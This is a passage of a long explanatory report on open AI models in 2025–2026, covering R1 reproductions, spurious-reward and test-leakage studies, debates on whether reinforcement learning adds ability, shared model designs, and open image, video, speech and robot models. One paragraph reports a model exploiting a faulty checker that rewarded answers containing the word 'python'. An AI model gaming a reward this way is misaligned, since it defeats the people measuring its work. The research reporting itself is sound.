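R1 came out on 20 January. By 24 January, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had put *TinyZero* online, a small reproduction of R1-Zero based on Qwen2.5 models. They trained the models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and a short program can check any answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* reports that the three-billion-parameter model learned to search through combinations and check its own work. TinyZero's example script uses two graphics cards. The $30 cost isn't comparable with the $202,000 DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, because it covered training on only one game, but the project let a student group study the same training process.

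Larger projects followed in the next three months.

| Project | Date in 2025 | Starting model | What its makers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on Countdown |
| Open-R1 | January | Mainly Qwen | Rebuilt training code and data that DeepSeek had not released |
| s1 | January | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions |
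| R1-V | February | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | Reinforcement learning on counting objects in pictures |
| VLM-R1 | February | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Reinforcement learning on locating objects from a description |
| DAPO | March | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Changed GRPO and published the system |
| Vision-R1 | March | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on maths with pictures |
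| DeepCoder | April | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 14 billion | Reinforcement learning on programming problems |

Hugging Face's Open-R1 aimed to fill the gaps in DeepSeek's release. The s1 project selected 1,000 problems and fine-tuned Qwen on a Google model's solutions to them, without using reinforcement learning. When the finished model was about to stop reasoning too early, s1 added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This supports the idea that a good base model needs only a few examples to start reasoning at length, although s1 depended on a stronger closed model to write the solutions.

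DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, fixed some weaknesses of GRPO. It discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, since the model learns nothing from them, and it raises the upper clipping limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more. In later tests by another group, models from DAPO and from a similar project, Oat-Zero, initially scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models on AIME 2024.

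The method moved easily to vision-language models because a program can also check the answers to some questions about pictures. For example, it can compare a count with the correct number, or measure how much a box drawn by the model overlaps the correct box. Researchers could leave the image encoder and connecting layers of Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL as they were and change only the training.

Nearly all of these projects started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. R1 was too big for most groups to train, so they mainly used its training method and, in some cases, its answers. Their speed therefore depended as much on Alibaba's small base models as on DeepSeek's release. It also depended on free training software such as veRL, which TinyZero used. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) argues that R1 made reasoning, previously available only through closed interfaces, something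 developers could download, distil and fine-tune.

It is harder to say how long this work would have taken without DeepSeek. GRPO and Tülu 3 were already public, and other laboratories were trying to work out how o1 had been trained. But R1 very likely brought much of the work forward, given the dates and the fact that TinyZero and Open-R1 explicitly set out to reproduce it.

### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

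In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), a paper from the University of Washington, Ai2 and Berkeley, tested how much the reward itself contributed. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the rule for rewarding answers. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
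|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

On Qwen, a reward decided by coin toss, which carries no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. OLMo 2 improved clearly only when correct answers were rewarded, and Llama 3.1 improved only when the reward was at least somewhat informative. Shao and colleagues also tried two recently published methods that seemed to work with very little supervision, and found that they worked on Qwen but often failed on the other model families.

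Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already reasoned in Python code before this training. About 65% of its answers included such code, although the model could not run it. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with the coin toss or the wrong answers raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the training's effect on these models was to make them use code reasoning more.

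The paper's own figures suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. If the two kinds of answer had kept the same accuracy, moving from 65% to 90% code would have raised the total score from 49.4% to

$$0.9 \times 60.9 + 0.1 \times 28.0 = 57.6\%$$

That is a gain of about 8 points, and even using code in every answer would have added only 11.5. The coin toss added 21.4, so something else must also have made the answers more accurate.

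Random rewards change the model in a consistent direction, even though the resulting advantages are positive as often as negative and should cancel out. The paper's 2026 revision attributes this to clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 60% can rise by up to 12 percentage points, while a token with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. Because the limit holds back unlikely tokens more, random updates gradually favour whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math included a useful habit.

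*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputed this. They calculated that the clipping effect is too weak to teach the model anything directly. They argued that it makes the model more confident and less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and argued that such gains were not limited to Qwen-Math. But QwQ is also an Alibaba model, so Llama is the only separate family, and other groups found that it benefited little or not at all.

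A more recent experiment used OLMo 2, for which Ai2 publishes versions from different points in training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two of these versions on identical answers with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The researchers also replaced the maths questions with random tokens, and the result was very different depending on whether they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem above the tokens. They concluded that random rewards can strengthen a skill when the model already has it and something in the prompt brings it out.

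### Leaked test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They asked models to complete MATH-500 problems from only the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test published after Qwen2.5, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

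This is strong evidence that many of the test questions were in Qwen's training data. To test whether the leak explained the gains, Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that bad rewards had only helped Qwen recall what it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's layers and also argued that training with bad rewards shifts it towards retrieving stored answers.

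The arithmetic experiment does not prove that leaked questions explain the gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways too. For example, a habit of reasoning in code could help with a word problem but be useless for multiplying fractions by hand. Still, results in the original study also hint at leakage. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the rewards that ignored the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

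Prompt format also inflated some results. Qwen's base models did much worse when researchers wrapped the question in the official chat template, which is the usual starting point for this kind of training. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only returned the model to its score without the template. Almost any training method would therefore look good if the template score were the baseline.

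The programs that mark the answers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies cites a test in which four widely used marking set-ups for mathematics accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were correct but written in a different form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. The way software picks the final answer out of a response can change a score on the MATH problems by up to 10 points, which is more than some of the improvements that papers reported in 2025.

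Training can tolerate many random marking errors. One study in the survey flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. Errors that a model can learn to exploit do more damage. In a controlled test, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

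Researchers still disagree about what causes the random-reward gains. Leaked questions, useful habits and the clipping rule may all contribute, in proportions that depend on the model. They disagree much less about the practical advice, which is to test a new method on several model families, include problems written after the models were trained, and run a version with random rewards as a control.

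Open weights both caused this problem and made it possible to correct. Many groups chose Qwen because it was free, small and good at mathematics, so a peculiarity of that one model family affected a whole literature. But outsiders found the peculiarity within six months of R1's release, because they could retrain the same models with other rewards. Alibaba kept its training data private, so Wu and colleagues had to infer the leak from truncated questions. They would not have needed to do this with OLMo, whose training data is public.

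### Does the training add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. It solves about 5% of the problems with one attempt each, but nearly all of them with 100, since $1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$. If training produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 60% in both cases, which is far better than the base model with one attempt and clearly worse with 100.

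Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, though less extreme. They mostly tested trained models that other groups had released, including DAPO's, and compared each with the base model it was trained from. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming and for a Qwen2.5-VL model that answered questions about pictures.

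Lucky guesses could have produced some of the base models' correct answers, so the researchers read the reasoning behind those answers on the hardest problems. On the grade-school math test GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because the code has to pass every test. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation extended what a model could solve, because the student learns from a stronger teacher.

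Yue and colleagues did not dispute that the trained model is more useful to someone who wants one good answer. Their result matters for predicting progress, because if reinforcement learning can only bring out what is already in the base model, small groups that run it on downloaded weights will eventually reach a limit that only a better base model can raise. The limit would resemble the one Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023, when they trained LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

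Several replies appeared in 2026. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a total score can hide gains. It tracked individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that it had failed in all 256 attempts. The model also lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly cancelled out the gains. When the researchers kept only the updates from problems on which the model had failed all eight attempts, the trained model beat the base model at 256 attempts on difficult tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the problems come in a suitable order.

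Other groups studied the models' internals and reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features connected with reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end. The researchers took this as a sign of new ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers the model gave, but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, and neither directly shows whether a model can solve a new kind of problem.

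*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), from November, offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its experiments, the model kept relying on features it already had, so it improved mostly on easy problems. It could learn hard problems, which extended its range, but it forgot some easy ones as it did. This forgetting hid the gains on subjects it had trained on heavily, but it forgot little on unfamiliar subjects, so the total number of problems it solved when given many attempts could rise.

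By late 2026, the evidence contradicts the strongest version of the sceptical claim, that this training never adds ability. The weaker version is well supported, since most of the gain in the 2025 replications came from making existing skills more dependable. Those replications were also small. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts in training. Shao and colleagues suggested that such training only brings out existing skills, but they limited that suggestion to the amounts of computing that open projects used. The results provide little evidence about what a large laboratory can achieve with much longer training on harder problems.

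### Laboratories reusing each other's designs

Large developers also built on DeepSeek's published work, mostly by borrowing its model designs and training their own weights. They drew mainly on DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model that R1 was built on. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 combined three features that made a very large model cheaper to train or run.

Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. An ordinary attention layer stores key and value vectors for every earlier token, and these can fill a graphics card's memory. V3 stores one much shorter vector per token and computes the keys and values from it.

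V3 also has a new way to share work among its experts. Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use, which competed with the goal of predicting text well. V3 instead adds a small number to each expert's routing score, which the training software raises for underused experts and lowers for overused ones.

The third feature, multi-token prediction, trains the model to predict an extra token beyond the next one. This gives it more to learn from each sentence, and the extra predictions can later speed up text generation.

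Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely follows V3's design. It uses latent attention and a similar arrangement of experts, but has more experts and fewer attention heads. Moonshot could therefore put its effort into other work, such as the optimiser and the training data. Because the designs are alike, hosting companies needed only small changes to run K2 on software written for V3.

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-4.5 the same month and borrowed from DeepSeek more selectively. It used DeepSeek's method for balancing experts and its multi-token prediction, but kept a more conventional form of attention. Z.ai also gave the model more layers, with fewer experts in each, because it found that deeper models reasoned better. In 2026, it built GLM-5 with sparse attention, a newer DeepSeek method in which each token draws on only a selected part of the earlier text.

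A laboratory that copies a design avoids many failed experiments but still has to pay for training. Deep Cogito, an American start-up, avoided most of the training cost by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3's weights to make Cogito v2.1. Hugging Face describes Cogito v2.1 as the leading American open-weight model at its release in November 2025. Hugging Face also says that Chinese laboratories arrived at similar designs without formally cooperating, because they faced the same shortages of computing power and money. R1's success also encouraged more of them to release their weights, which gave each laboratory more published designs to borrow from.

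## 2025–2026: open models for images, video, speech and robots

By late 2026 anyone could download models that make video with sound, hold a spoken conversation or control a robot arm. Developers rarely built these models from scratch. Most contain an open language or vision-language model, and most of those that generate images, video or movements use flow matching, which is closely related to the diffusion method behind Stable Diffusion.

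### Flow matching

Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in a picture. In flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues described in 2022, the model predicts a direction instead. The training software takes a compressed picture $z$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

The mixtures lie on a straight line from the picture to the noise, and the direction along that line is always $\epsilon - z$. Training then works as it does for Stable Diffusion, with the predicted direction $v_\theta$ in place of the predicted noise and $\tau(y)$ again standing for the encoded caption:

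$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert (\epsilon - z) - v_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Generation again starts from pure noise, but each step now goes against the predicted direction. Suppose one number in the picture should be 2 and the noise there is −1. The direction is −1 − 2 = −3, so each of four equal steps adds 0.75, taking the number from −1 to 2.

The model could produce a picture in one big step if it predicted the direction perfectly. But at the start it has only noise and a caption, which fit many different pictures. It predicts the average of the directions to all of them, and a single step along that average gives a blur. Taking small steps lets it correct its direction as the picture takes shape. Its path therefore curves, though usually less than in older diffusion models, so it needs fewer steps.

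The two methods are closely related. On this straight line, a prediction of the noise converts directly into a prediction of the direction, $(\epsilon - z_t)/(1-t)$. The methods differ in the mixing formula and in how much weight training gives each noise level. In 2024, Esser, Rombach and others from the Stable Diffusion group found that it helped to train more often on middle values of $t$, where the direction is hardest to predict.

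### Image generators

Much of that group left Stability AI to found Black Forest Labs, which released the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 in August 2024. The company sold the best version, pro, only through its programming interface. It published another version, dev, for non-commercial use and a faster one, schnell, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are distilled models. Dev makes one prediction where a model would normally make two, one with the prompt and one without, and schnell generates an image in one to four steps.

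Distillation makes a model faster to run but harder to fine-tune, a problem outsiders also worked on. A developer known as Lodestone Rock cut schnell to 8.9 billion parameters, retrained it without distillation and published the result as Chroma. Hobbyists made thousands of smaller derivatives within months, including the models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image followed in August 2025, with 20 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. It was unusually good at putting legible text into pictures, including long passages of Chinese. Its text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, can also read images, so the editing version runs the original picture through both Qwen2.5-VL, to capture what it depicts, and the compression network, to preserve how it looks.

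Closed image models still led in early 2026. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces a February ranking based on people's votes between pairs of pictures. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 came first with a rating of 1248. Black Forest Labs came fifth with 1169 for FLUX.2 Max, whose weights it did not release. New open image models keep appearing, such as the six-billion-parameter LLaDA-Image of September 2026, which Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists under the Apache 2.0 license.

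### From pictures to video

Video models process much more data than image models. Alibaba's Wan 2.1 makes five-second clips of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels. Its compression network shrinks each frame's width and height by a factor of eight and merges every four frames after the first, which leaves 21 grids of 160 by 90 positions. The model then turns each two-by-two block of positions into one token, for a total of 21 × 80 × 45 = 75,600 tokens. Stable Diffusion works on 4,096 positions for an image. Because attention compares every token with every other, Wan's clip takes about 340 times as many comparisons per layer.

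| Model | Released | Makes | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | Images | 12 billion | Apache 2.0 (schnell); non-commercial (dev) |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | December 2024 | Video | 13 billion | Own licence, not valid in the EU, UK or South Korea |
| Wan 2.1 | February 2025 | Video | 1.3 and 14 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | Video | 27 billion, 14 active | Apache 2.0 |
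| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Images | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | July 2026 | Video with sound | 33 billion | Own licence, with regional and revenue limits |

The largest Wan 2.2 model is an unusual mixture of experts with two networks of 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early, noisy steps, which settle the layout and movement, and the other handles the later steps, which add detail. The model switches between them based on the noise level, without a router to choose experts for each token.

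Wan became a popular base for research because its smallest version ran in about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The LightX2V project distilled Wan 2.1 from around 50 steps to four. The original makes two predictions per step, so this cut the total from about 100 predictions to four. Self Forcing, from another group, retrained the small Wan to produce each frame from the ones before it, and reached 17 frames a second on one chip. Both projects needed the weights because they changed how the model generates video.

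The next leader among open models was LTX-2, from the Israeli company Lightricks. Aigazine reported ratings of 1,198 for LTX-2 and 1,130 for Wan 2.2 on silent clips, which means people would prefer LTX-2 about 60% of the time. According to gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026), the latest version of the model produces several connected shots in one run, edits real footage and saves files in a format that film studios use.

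### The leading open video models of 2026

In the middle of 2026, open video models were still far behind closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, shows people two clips made from the same prompt and turns their votes into ratings. In June, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The best open model, a version of LTX-2.3, was eighteenth with 976. At those ratings, it would have lost about four in five comparisons with either of them. The gap was almost as wide for silent clips, so sound was not the main problem.

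MiniMax, a Chinese company, closed most of this gap with H3, which it announced in July and released as open weights shortly afterwards. In August, H3 scored 1,184 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which ranks models on animating a still picture. Seedance 2.0 scored 1,191, a difference too small to rank one above the other. The two lists cover different tasks, so they don't show how the same gap changed over time, but no open model had been near the top before.

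H3 has two generators, each with 33 billion parameters. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026), one works from text alone or from a first or last frame, while the other accepts up to twelve reference files, such as pictures of a character, a clip of a movement or a recording of a voice. Both use a text and image encoder from Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL to process instructions. Based on the sizes in vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running the model, all the parts take up about 195 gigabytes at 16 bits, or 128 with only one generator loaded. Quantising one generator to 4 bits would reduce that generator to about 17 gigabytes.

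Outsiders began to build on it at once. One developer made *MiniMax Director*, which replaces the single prompt box with a timeline that has separate tracks for picture, camera and sound. In October the company Pika released a version that needs only six steps, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). It appears to be based on MiniMax's model, given the model's name, its "post-trained H3 architecture" and the same limit of twelve reference files.

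Models with the H3 name now lead the open video rankings. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, from late November, MiniMax H3 scores 1159, Pika's version 1124 and the best LTX-2.5 model 939. Pika charges $2.10 per minute of video and MiniMax $4.80. In the image-to-video list, *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, MiniMax H3 is almost level with Hyperflow H3 from Video Rebirth. The prevalence of H3 models resembles the founder effect that Cebrian found among vision-language models.

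Filters complicate comparisons with closed models. H3 also came first in a Chinese ranking in October, with 71.46 points to 67.38 for Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. But 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) notes that Gemini, Seedance 2.5 and PixVerse V6 scored zero on some tasks because their rules on real people, clip length or content stopped them from producing a video. Part of H3's lead may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than better video.

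The largest model in this group is MAGI-2, which the start-up Sand.ai announced in November 2026. According to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), it has 480 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active, and led Artificial Analysis's ranking for animating pictures. It processes text, video and sound tokens as one sequence in a single network, which helps it match lip movements to speech.

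Sand.ai changed the mixture-of-experts design to make a model of this size quicker to train. Normally, a router picks experts for each token, and the software then sends the whole token to the chips that hold them. If many tokens are routed to the same experts, some chips have more work and the rest must wait for them to finish. MAGI-2 cuts each token into slices and sends every slice to a fixed chip, where a local router picks from the experts stored there. This makes traffic between chips predictable, and training ran about 22% faster than with a comparable design.

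In one demonstration, MAGI-2 received a picture of a sudoku puzzle and generated a video that filled in the correct digits, without a language model working out the answer first. Sand.ai also reported that fine-tuning for attractive pictures made this kind of reasoning harder to bring out, so researchers studying it would do best with the weights from before that fine-tuning. So far Sand.ai has released a smaller preview model with 114 billion parameters and promised to release the full weights soon.

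### Models that listen and speak

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, an open model that transcribes speech. For years, a voice assistant built from open models chained three of them: one to transcribe, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. Each model added a delay, and the transcript didn't capture the speaker's tone.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, released in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, accepts text, images, audio and video, and replies in text and speech. It uses two mixture-of-experts networks, called the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and it processes all the inputs and generates the reply as text. The Talker has 3 billion parameters and turns the reply into speech while the Thinker is still generating it.

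The Talker produces sound in frames of 80 milliseconds. For each frame, it predicts one code that captures the main content of the sound, a small module adds codes for the finer detail, and a light network converts them all into a waveform. Speech can start before a sentence is finished, so Alibaba calculates that the first sound can come out after 234 milliseconds. The Talker also takes in features of the original sound and pictures, so it can match the tone of the conversation.

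Because the reply exists as text before it becomes speech, a developer can insert a safety filter or a database lookup between the two networks, or adjust the voice without retraining the network that generates the text. Both would be harder with a single network that produced sound directly.

Alibaba tested whether adding images and sound to a language model makes it worse at text. It trained three models of the same size on matched data, one for text, one for text and images, and one for text, images and sound. The combined model did as well on text as the text-only model, but the images and sound brought no measurable gain. Adding sound seemed to help the model with images.

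In March 2026, Alibaba announced Qwen3.5-Omni, which kept the two-part split and added a method for synchronizing text and speech, because a sentence takes far fewer text tokens than sound codes. Alibaba launched the model through its own interface rather than as a download. Google's Gemma 4, from the same spring, is open. Its smallest versions accept sound but answer only in text.

### Multimodal from the start, or later

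Developers often call a model "natively multimodal", but they mean different things by it. In the strictest sense, the training data included pictures from the beginning. MiniMax says it trained M3, a language model with about 428 billion parameters, on mixed data "from the very first step". Meta described Llama 4 in similar terms in 2025, as did Alibaba for Qwen3.5.

Moonshot used the same word for Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, but made that model by training the finished text model K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Google lists images and sound in Gemma 4's main training data, but this doesn't show when in training they were added. In August 2026, DeepSeek took the older approach and released a separate experimental model for reading images, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp.

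If the text model was trained first, the developer may have released it separately, and people adapting the model can then attach their own encoder or measure how training on images changed it. A model trained on all types of data together has no earlier text-only version to compare it with.

### How a language model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model takes a camera picture and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, which Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released in June 2024, was the first widely used open one. It joins two image encoders to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and generates movements as tokens, as a language model generates words.

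Each movement has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The software divides the usual range of each number into 256 steps. If the hand normally moves between −2 and +2 centimetres at a time, each step covers 0.16 millimetres, and a movement of 0.51 centimetres falls in step 160. OpenVLA represents each step with one of the 256 tokens that Llama 2 used least. Predicting a movement then works like predicting seven words, so the software used to train language models can also train OpenVLA.

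The researchers trained OpenVLA on 970,000 recorded demonstrations from many laboratories. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a closed Google model with 55 billion parameters. When OpenVLA was fine-tuned for new tasks, LoRA reached a 68.2% success rate, compared with 69.7% for full fine-tuning, and took 10 to 15 hours on one chip.

With the model quantised to 4 bits, the robot succeeded as often as at 16 bits, but at 8 bits its success rate fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. The 8-bit version ran more slowly on the graphics card used in the tests, so the robot reacted too late, whereas a similar delay would not change a chatbot's answer.

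OpenVLA produced at most about six movements a second. π0, from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence, instead plans 50 movements at once, enough for one second of motion on a fast robot. It adds a small network to an open vision-language model from Google and generates the whole plan by flow matching in ten steps, starting from random numbers instead of the noisy picture an image generator would use.

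Flow matching suits this job because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that learns the average movement will hit it. A flow matching model starts from noise and produces a movement that passes on one side or the other. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, used it to fold laundry, and released the weights in February 2025.

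Hugging Face's SmolVLA, released in June 2025, showed that data from amateurs could greatly improve a robot model. It has 450 million parameters and learned from about 23,000 demonstrations that people had uploaded to the Hub, many recorded with cheap robot arms on desks. Training on this data raised its success rate on three table-top tasks from 51.7% to 78.3%. The much larger π0 succeeded 61.7% of the time, but these were simple tasks on one type of arm, so the results don't show that SmolVLA is better in general.

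In 2026, more companies released models that simulate a robot's surroundings. gen-ai.news' *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (2026) describes a family of models that generate video of what would happen after a given action. A laboratory can use these videos to create training data, or to train a robot's control model in simulation without breaking anything.

### Robot data on the Hub

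Sharing data matters more in robotics than in images, video or speech, because nobody had billions of recordings of robot arms to train on, whereas language models could learn from the web. Hugging Face (2026) counted 1,145 robotics datasets on its Hub in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025. Its free library, LeRobot, made sharing much easier by recording and uploading demonstrations in a common format.

The number of robotics datasets kept growing. Hugging Face's autumn report put it at 15 times the figure of a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The two growth rates can't be multiplied together because their periods overlap. The counting method may also have changed, since the spring report ranked robotics first among dataset categories, well ahead of text generation, while the autumn report ranked it second, behind text generation.

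The number of datasets is also a poor measure of how much data there is. The uploads used to train SmolVLA averaged about 50 demonstrations each. RoboMIND, a single dataset from a robotics centre in Beijing, had over 107,000 in the version Hugging Face described. By September 2026 it had more than 300,000, collected in a training facility with over 150 robots, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026).

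Chinese institutions publish much of the most popular robot data. AgiBotWorld2026, from the company AgiBot, and a collection from Peking University each had more than 900,000 downloads in the month before the autumn report. 杨 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* that AgiBot recorded its data in real homes, hotels, shops and warehouses, and rebuilt the same places in simulation. Hobbyists' datasets add variety, but anyone who needs many hours of recordings of careful two-handed work still depends on a few organisations that can afford rooms full of robots.

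### Where open models trail, and what developers keep back

The widest gap between closed and open models in the autumn figures was on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the other open models scored below 10%, according to 凤凰网科技. Among open generators, still-image models looked weakest early in the year, and video models improved fastest. Robot models have no comparable ranking because closed and open ones are seldom tested on the same tasks and machines.

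Several developers release the weights of good models but withhold those of better ones. Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2, but Artificial Analysis's June list does not mark Wan 2.6 as open-weight. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led that list, and RCTV noted that its weights were still missing although the model's website called it "fully open-sourced". ByteDance keeps Seedance closed. The most likely reason is that these companies sell video by the minute and free copies would compete with them, though they have not said so.

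Others hold back part of a model. The Decoder reports that MiniMax released H3 without the module that raises the picture to 2K resolution or the one that turns prompts and reference files into a structured plan. People who run H3 themselves get 768p and have to write the plan by hand. Pika likewise offers higher resolutions only through its own service. Outsiders can still fine-tune or study the generator, so holding back these parts affects filmmakers more than researchers.

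The open licence for MiniMax's H3 does not cover the United States, the European Union, Britain or South Korea, though the paid service works everywhere. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, the company says it excluded these places because their rules on people's likenesses, copyright and AI-generated video are still changing, and because Hollywood studios are suing it in the United States. It also cannot enforce its safeguards on downloaded copies. It describes the exclusion as "not yet", and people in those regions can apply for a separate licence.

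Users objected that the excluded regions include much of the community to which MiniMax had advertised an open release. One pointed out that the application form required a company name, which a hobbyist doesn't have. Another noted that anyone can still download the files, so only companies will obey the restriction, which is probably right. The clause may limit MiniMax's legal exposure, but it mainly keeps out careful users, such as university laboratories and established firms.

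## 2025–2026: who releases open models, who uses them and how far they trail

In August 2024, 44% of new derivatives of the leading open language models came from Meta's Llama family. By February 2026, Llama's share had fallen to 11%, and Alibaba's Qwen had 69%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) traces this change through about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. American companies have released much stronger open models since then, but in December 2026 the best open model was still Chinese.

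### From Llama to Qwen

Europe's Mistral was the early favourite, and its models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama 3 and 3.1 overtook it in 2024, and Qwen began to gain popularity with Qwen2.5 that September. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads a year later, and by March 2026 it had 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million.

Alibaba releases models in many sizes, and the small ones get most of its downloads. In February 2026, six of its Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads, including automated ones. That was about as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek leads among models of more than 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads.

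Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not win users back. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Among its ten most-used open models each month, Llama's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that no Llama model was still in the top ten. Chinese models' share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months.

Over the same years, developers disclosed less about how they trained their models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that models with available training data received 79% of downloads in 2022 and about 40% in 2025.

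### The Western return

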